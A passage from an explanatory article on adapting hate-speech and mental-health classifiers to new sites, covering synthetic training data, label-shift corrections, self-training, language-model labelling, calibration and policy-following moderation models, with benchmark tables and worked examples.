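| Classifier | HateXplain | HateBenchSet | Davidson | Measuring Hate Speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PersonaHate only | 66.7 | 87.1 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa, PersonaHate only | 71.3 | 88.9 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
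| Pooled RoBERTa | 71.7 | 82.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| Pooled RoBERTa, then PersonaHate | 74.1 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), prompt only | 69.3 | 78.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), PersonaHate | 77.1 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), prompt only | 79.1 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 81.1 |

DeBERTa came within a point of the pooled model's average, even though it trained on no real posts and the pool included tweets from three of the four benchmarks. Its best score was on HateBenchSet, which, like its training data, was written by language models and covers the same 34 groups. On the three benchmarks written by people, it averaged 73.7, compared with 77.1 for the pooled model. Its lowest score was 70.9, on Measuring Hate Speech.

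Adding PersonaHate to the pooled model raised its average score by half a point but lowered its score on Davidson by six points. The researchers did not train the same DeBERTa on one real dataset, so the gain over a plain fine-tuned model is unknown.

The tests were also easier than real moderation, because the researchers removed posts labelled "offensive", which classifiers most often confuse with hate. They used HateXplain to decide that four of the six votes should count as hate, so the dataset was not entirely new to the method.

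PersonaHate compares the effects of variety and size more clearly than the pooled tweets do, and variety had the larger effect. With 2,000 training texts, going from one group and one writing model to 34 groups and eight models raised DeBERTa's average F1 from 64.5 to 72.6. Increasing the number of texts to 67,000, with the same variety, added another five points.

Synthetic posts can also prepare a classifier for topics missing from its training data. The team generated 540 passages about six newer topics, such as hostility over masks and vaccines, and trained the smaller Llama model on them. Its F1 on real posts about these topics rose from 61.0 to 76.7. Someone preparing a classifier for a new site could do the same knowing only what the site's users argue about.

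### Changed texts and changed definitions

If two sites label the same text differently, a classifier that receives only the text will be wrong on at least one of them, however it was trained. These methods can therefore prepare a classifier for unfamiliar texts, but not for a change in what the label means.

Pooling and synthetic posts mainly address changed text, because they expose the classifier to more groups, topics and styles. The pooled classifier learns a blend of thirteen definitions of hate, and PersonaHate's classifiers learn the definition its voters applied. PEACE and CADET also address changed text, so they help when a site expresses the same hostility in different words, but not when the same taunt is banter on one site and abuse on another.

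Adversarial training that hides the site from a classifier can make a change in definitions harder to handle, because a classifier that receives a subreddit's name can apply that community's rules. Hiding the site therefore makes sense only when the label means the same thing across the sites.

The checklist in xList-Hate is the best suited to changed definitions, because the definition is mostly in the tree, which is easy to change. Under HatEval's guidelines, for example, claims that immigrants compete for government resources count as hate. A moderator could cover these claims without labelling any posts, by adding a rule that a "yes" to the question about blame is enough to classify a post as hate. But a tree can only use the answers to the checklist's ten questions. None of them is about which group the post attacks, so restricting the label to women and immigrants, as HatEval does,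 would require another question. Girón and colleagues trained all their trees on source labels, so editing a tree to fit a new site's rules is still untested.

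## Adapting a classifier with posts from the new site

Developers who have some information from the new site can use it to adapt the classifier instead of guessing which cues will transfer. The simplest method needs only the share of the site's posts that belong to each class. Others need unlabelled posts, and the most effective need posts that people have labelled using the site's definition of each class. A large language model can also work from the site's written policy.

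### Correcting scores for new class rates

If only the class rates differ between two sites (label shift), the classifier needs no retraining. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p_T(y\mid x)=\frac{p_S(y\mid x)\,p_T(y)/p_S(y)}{\sum_{y'}p_S(y'\mid x)\,p_T(y')/p_S(y')}$$

Here $S$ is the source and $T$ the target. The formula multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its target rate to its source rate, then rescales the scores to add up to one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless comments gives a comment a score of 0.5, and only 5% of comments on the target are hostile. The corrected score is

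$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1.9}=0.05$$

A comment that looks equally typical of both classes is therefore as likely to be hostile as a random comment on the site. The correction changes a score of 0.95 to 0.5, so with two classes it has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95.

This correction has little effect on overconfident scores. In the mental-health study, 57% of the Kaggle posts had the label "depression" and 29% "normal", compared with 7% and 81% of the Reddit comments. If a model gives a Reddit comment a score of 0.6 for depression and 0.4 for normal, the correction lowers the depression score to 0.06. If the scores are 0.999 and 0.001, it lowers the depression score only to 0.98.

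Developers can measure how common each class is on the new site by labelling a random sample of its posts. With 400 posts and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. They can also estimate the rates without labels, using a method by Saerens and colleagues. It starts with a guess at the rates, uses it to correct the classifier's scores for all the new site's posts, averages the corrected scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the rates settle. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) points out that this method assumes calibrated scores, which modern networks don't produce, but reports that it works very well after suitable recalibration.

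Another way to estimate the rate uses only the classifier's decisions:

$$\text{positive rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of hostile comments on the source site and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If it flags 14% of comments on the target site, the estimated share of hostile comments there is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80, or 5%. But if unfamiliar slang doubles the false positive rate on the target site, the classifier will flag 23.5% of comments when the true share is 5%, and the same formula will give an estimate of 17%.

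Correcting for class rates can't fix a classifier that relies on a shortcut. In the two-cue example, half the posts on each site are depressive, so the correction changes nothing and accuracy on the new site stays at 50%.

### Weighting source posts that resemble the target

If only the texts differ (covariate shift), developers can retrain the classifier with more weight on source posts that resemble target posts. Importance weighting multiplies each source post's penalty by

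$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

A second classifier, trained to guess the site from the text using equal numbers of posts from each, can estimate this ratio. If it gives a source post an 80% chance of coming from the target, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This needs unlabelled target posts but no target labels. (Weights can also depend on the class. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the ratio of class rates can serve either to correct finished scores or to weight posts in retraining.)

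The weights become extreme when few source posts resemble the target. Suppose 100 of 10,000 source posts are as short as tweets, while 90% of target posts are that short. Each short source post gets a weight of 90 and each long one about 0.1. A common estimate of how many equally weighted posts such a set is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which gives about 123 here. Training would depend almost entirely on the 100 short posts. If most of those happened to be normal, as may be true of short texts in the Kaggle data, the classifier would learn even more firmly that short posts are normal.

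Importance weighting fails for texts on the new site that resemble nothing in the source data. The ratio would require dividing by zero, and there are no labelled examples to give more weight to, so the classifier's decisions about those texts are still guesses.

Weighting doesn't help the two-cue classifier either. Posts whose two cues disagree make up 32% of the source and 50% of the target, so they get more weight. But 89% of source posts with the hashtag and no despair are depressive, however much weight they get. The classifier's best weights for the two cues therefore stay the same, and its accuracy stays at 50%.

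### When a classifier labels its own training data

Self-training lets the classifier label the target posts itself. In the hate-speech study by Shubeli and colleagues, a BERT classifier trained on one dataset labelled unlabelled posts from another. The researchers kept the posts it labelled with at least 85% confidence, treated those labels as correct, and fine-tuned the original classifier on these posts. They repeated this for up to six rounds.

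With self-training, mean AUC over the six transfers fell from 0.672 to 0.647. The classifier trained on HatEval never reached 85% confidence, so its two transfers were unchanged. Over the other four, the mean fell more, from 0.665 to 0.627. Only the transfer from Davidson to HateXplain improved, from 0.690 to 0.715.

The two-cue example shows how confident errors reinforce themselves. The classifier is at least 89% confident about every target post, so all of them pass the filter. It labels every post with the hashtag "depressive" and gives every other post the opposite label, regardless of wording. In the new training data, the hashtag agrees with the label 100% of the time, up from 95% in the source, while despairing wording agrees only 50% of the time, down from 70%.

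Further training makes the classifier rely more and more on the hashtag and less on the wording. Accuracy stays at 50%, but AUC falls from 0.60 towards 0.50 because the wording no longer helps to rank two posts that both have the hashtag or both lack it. A confidence filter removes low-confidence predictions, which are not necessarily the wrong ones.

Shubeli and colleagues compared several other methods that need no human labels from the target.

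| Method | Mean AUC over six transfers |
|---|---|
| Self-training | 0.647 |
| No adaptation | 0.672 |
| Three classifiers that label posts for one another | 0.703 |
| Further pretraining on target posts, then training on source labels | 0.711 |
| The same, with both kinds of training continuing together | 0.715 |
| Training on both of the other datasets | 0.731 |
| Self-training only where BERT and LLaMA-3 agree | 0.778 |
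| BERT trained on LLaMA-3's labels | 0.861 |
| LLaMA-3 itself | 0.874 |

The three-classifier method trains each classifier on target posts to which the other two give the same label. All three learned from the same source dataset, so they can rely on the same shortcut. About half of the method's gain came from averaging three classifiers' scores. Training on two datasets, which needs no target posts, beat every method that used target posts but not LLaMA-3.

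### Labels from a larger language model

The LLaMA-3 model in these tests has eight billion parameters and was not fine-tuned on any of the three datasets. The researchers prompted it about each post with ten wordings of the question, each with the same two labelled examples, and averaged the probabilities it gave for "hateful". Its AUC was 0.945 on Davidson, 0.877 on HateXplain and 0.799 on HatEval.

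Running such a model on every new post takes much more computation than running BERT. The researchers therefore used LLaMA-3 once, to label the unlabelled target posts, and fine-tuned BERT on the posts it labelled with at least 85% confidence. These BERT classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.861. They scored about 0.97 on Davidson, better than LLaMA-3, but about three points lower than LLaMA-3 on the other two datasets.

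This works better than self-training because LLaMA-3 did not learn shortcuts from the source dataset's labels. But judged by each dataset's own labels, 7% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong on Davidson, 24% on HatEval and 35% on HateXplain. On HateXplain, 99% of these errors were false positives. Training can average out random mistakes, but BERT can learn a consistent tendency to label too many posts hateful.

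Training on labels from a weak model can make a classifier worse. Shubeli and colleagues repeated the tests on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, using the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B as the labeller. OLMo-1B had an AUC of 0.357, worse than guessing. Training on its labels lowered the BERT classifiers' average AUC from 0.632 to 0.371. The researchers note that a small sample of human labels could have revealed the problem in advance.

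LLaMA-3's scores may be inflated, because all three hate-speech datasets were public before it was trained and could have been in its training data. Meta has not released that data, so nobody outside the company can check. The pretraining text of OLMo-7B, a larger relative of OLMo-1B, is public and contains between 34% and 60% of the test posts in each dataset. OLMo-7B had a mean AUC of 0.873 on the three datasets, almost the same as LLaMA-3.

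The researchers removed every ToxiGen text that matched OLMo's training data under a rule they had fixed beforehand. OLMo-7B still scored 0.870, so a model can score highly without having memorised test posts. It is still unknown whether memorisation contributed to LLaMA-3's score.

### Rescaling confidence with a few hundred labels

With some labelled target posts, developers can correct a classifier's confidence even if they leave everything else alone. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores $z$ for all classes by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

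$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. In a two-class task, if a post's raw scores differ by 5.88, the classifier's confidence is 99.7%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 8 lowers that to 68%.

Pall and Yadav used a tenth of each target collection (625 Reddit comments and 286 tweets) to find the temperature that gave the lowest average penalty. The best temperatures ranged from 3.1 to 9.5, which shows how overconfident the models were. On the remaining posts, mean calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.044. For RoBERTa on tweets, it fell from 0.509 to 0.018.

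Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. RoBERTa still classified only about 46% of tweets correctly, but its average confidence was now close to 46% too, so someone reading the scores can tell that the model is often wrong. For the two-cue classifier on the target, the best temperature is about 14, which lowers average confidence from 93% to 55% and leaves accuracy at 50%.

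Pall and Yadav state that temperature scaling can't change AUC because it preserves the ranking of posts. With two classes this is correct, because the score depends only on the gap between two raw scores, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps them in order. Their models had four classes, and the probability of a class $c$ then depends on its gap to each of the others:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne c}e^{(z_j-z_c)/T}}$$

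Two posts can therefore change places, as in this invented example.

| | Raw scores | Depression, $T=1$ | Depression, $T=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | Normal 5, depression 3, anxiety −5, stress −5 | 12% | 33% |
| Post B | Depression 0, the others 0.5 each | 17% | 24% |

At first, B ranks above A for depression. A higher temperature gives more weight to A's very low scores for anxiety and stress, and A moves ahead. Pall and Yadav's figures show small AUC changes of this kind, between −0.010 and +0.033, which are far too small to repair the models' ranking.

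### Fine-tuning on the same posts

The same few hundred posts are much more useful as training data. Pall and Yadav fine-tuned each model on them for three more passes and tested it on the rest of the collection. The table shows AUC before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Reddit, 625 labels | Twitter, 286 labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.642 → 0.819 | 0.598 → 0.770 |
| RoBERTa | 0.634 → 0.862 | 0.606 → 0.805 |
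| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.681 → 0.846 | 0.611 → 0.961 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.701 → 0.925 | 0.608 → 0.822 |

The mean gain was 0.216, from a single training run per model and site. Some of this gain may come from the models' earlier training. GoEmotions-RoBERTa, the best on Reddit, had already trained on the same Reddit collection. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa's jump to 0.961 with only 286 tweets is hard to explain unless its earlier emotion training included the same tweets or similar ones. BERT and RoBERTa, which had no earlier emotion training, still had a large average gain of 0.19.

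The gain doesn't show whether the classifier had failed because of unfamiliar style or changed label meanings, but the distinction hardly matters to someone who only needs a working classifier.

Fine-tuning also reduced calibration error, to between 0.02 and 0.10. Temperature scaling without fine-tuning reduced it more in seven of the eight cases. A developer could do both, but would need to keep some labelled posts out of the fine-tuning to set the temperature.

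### Combining human and machine labels

Shubeli and colleagues measured how many human labels it takes to beat the methods that use none. They fine-tuned BERT either on human labels alone or on human labels plus high-confidence labels from LLaMA-3. When the two conflicted, they used the human label. The table shows mean AUC over the six transfers.

| Human labels from the target | Human labels only | With LLaMA-3's labels, posts chosen at random | Best combination for each transfer |
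|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 | – |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 | 0.894 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.914 |

For each transfer, the researchers used the best score achieved without human labels as the baseline. These baselines averaged 0.881. The first combination to beat the baseline needed 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the transfer. BERT trained on human labels alone beat it on only two of the six transfers, even with 2,000 labels.

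LLaMA-3's labels mainly save annotation work. They add 0.10 to AUC with 200 human labels but less than 0.01 with 2,000. The benefit of human labels also depends on the dataset. With 2,000 human labels, the best combination exceeded the reference score by about seven points on HatEval and two on HateXplain, but by only half a point on Davidson, where the reference score was already about 0.97.

The 0.914 is somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best combination for each transfer by its score on the test posts. The best single procedure averaged 0.906. The range of 200 to 800 labels is more reliable, since one procedure reached the threshold just as early on every transfer. That procedure started from LLaMA-3's labels and had people label the posts where LLaMA-3's confidence was lowest.

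The choice of posts to label mattered less than expected. With 200 labels, the five selection rules differed by less than 0.01 in mean AUC. Choosing posts on which BERT and LLaMA-3 disagreed did find more mistakes. LLaMA-3 misclassified 40% of those posts, compared with 26% of randomly chosen ones.

On HatEval's official test set, where some hashtags predict hate at different rates than in the training tweets, the combination the researchers tested always scored below LLaMA-3. With 2,000 human labels, BERT was still 8 to 11 points behind. A classifier adapted to one month's posts could have the same problem the next month, so the test posts should be newer than the training posts. On ToxiGen, the combinations also scored below both LLaMA-3 and OLMo-7B.

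### What adaptation does to the old site

Fine-tuning on a new site can damage a classifier's performance on the old one. Ren, Zhao and colleagues trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, a collection of English tweets labelled as offensive or not (*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, 2026). Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test set and 0.431 on English posts from MLMA, a hate-speech dataset. Because 88% of those posts count as offensive, labelling every one offensive would give a higher macro-F1 of 0.47.

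Fine-tuning on 500 MLMA posts raised macro-F1 on MLMA to 0.510 but lowered it on OLID to 0.435, the average of three training runs that scored 0.25, 0.37 and 0.69. Labeling every OLID test tweet offensive would score about 0.22, so the worst run may have labeled nearly all of them offensive. If so, part of the drop came from a misplaced threshold, which setting a separate threshold for each site could fix. AUC would help to settle this, but Ren and colleagues don't report it.

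Mixing old posts into the new training data limited the loss. When the researchers added OLID posts equal to 30% of the new data, macro-F1 was 0.754 on OLID and 0.538 on the English MLMA posts. This run used about 6,500 new posts in three languages instead of 500 in one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the old posts. Storing a separate copy of the classifier for each site avoids the problem.

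### Models that read a written policy

A fine-tuned classifier learns what counts as a violation from its training labels, so if the new site defines violations differently, people have to label posts again. A language model can instead be given the definition along with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual setup. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post, the model returns the probability of a violation, and the operator applies a threshold to that probability.

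The policy, like a community's name, lets the model label the same words differently on different sites, if the model follows the policy it receives.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model specifically to do this. Their method, contradictory example training, shows the model posts under conflicting policies, so it can't rely on memorising which posts are bad and has to use the policy text. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech and violent threats. The two lead authors work for the company that developed the model, so tests by other researchers would be valuable.

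In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a microblogging site. They gave the models Bluesky's policy and had them judge each post, including any images. Two of the researchers had labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe.

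| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

With about 27 unsafe posts, each recall figure has a margin of error of almost 20 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. But all four clearly found more unsafe posts than Bluesky's own system. A precision of 55% is also much better than the 2% calculated earlier for a simple threat classifier, although threats are rarer than unsafe posts overall.

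When the prompt contained only the names and short descriptions of the policy's forbidden categories, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Showing the models past decisions instead of the rules worked about as well for Gemini 3.5, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much.

Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which its developers fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms in conversations with AI models, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised its F1 to only 0.24, while the general model it came from, Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.44 with the same policy. This looks like another failure of transfer, in which training on one definition of harm made the model less able to apply a different one.

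### The cost of reading every post

Processing all 4,000 posts with Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents per post. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. At that price, processing every post would cost roughly $46,000 a day. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, processed 49 posts with images per minute on the researchers' equipment, so keeping up with Bluesky would take more than 50 copies running at once.

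CoPE takes less than 200 milliseconds per post on a single data-centre processor, so nine processors could classify 3.7 million posts a day even if each handled one post at a time. However, CoPE works only on text. A site could also use a large model to label a sample of posts and train a small classifier on those labels, as Shubeli and colleagues did, but the small classifier would need new labels whenever the policy changed.

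### Disagreement that remains

Models given the same policy still apply it differently. On Bluesky posts that the site had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually assigned the same label, with an agreement score of 0.78 out of 1. Where they differed, two of the researchers judged which label was better, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.27). In one case, Gemma 4 labeled a crude insult about Christ as intolerance, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it as only rude. One researcher accepted both labels, and the other preferred Gemma 4's.

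Reddit has thousands of policies where Bluesky has one, and the evidence on whether models can apply them is mixed. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,885 rules from 1,989 Reddit communities by asking which rule, if any, a comment broke. GPT-5.2 did only slightly better than trivial baselines, and larger models or more context helped little. Rules about civility and self-promotion were easier to apply than those specific to one community.

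*Asking for It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with small models trained for this task on moderation decisions from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar network of communities. These models beat earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules that weren't in their training data. The two studies used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training on real moderation decisions may matter more than a model's size.

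Moderators within one community also disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political subreddits and found that about one in seven was part of a case where moderators made conflicting decisions. Most of these disputes began with an automated moderator, which often removed comments because they contained a keyword. It removed one comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

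The researchers gave six language models each subreddit's description and rules and asked whether a comment should stay. They balanced the final decisions to keep or remove comments, so guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.5. The best model, Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed.

The 0.61 is low for undisputed cases, possibly because many removals have nothing to do with the comment itself. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators were reviewing the whole conversation, and a model that reads only the comment and the rules can't detect that. Newer models may do better on clear cases, but when two moderators reach opposite decisions about the same comment, any answer will contradict one of them.

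A practical response is to have people decide uncertain cases, which requires a confidence score that is lower when the classifier is more likely to be wrong. Mazzoni and Failla tested this on five moderation benchmarks. In several settings, the high-confidence decisions of Jev, the better of their two models, were reliable enough to support this division of work, but its confidence was not consistently calibrated. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding its errors. A site would therefore still need some labelled posts of its own to check such scores before relying on them.
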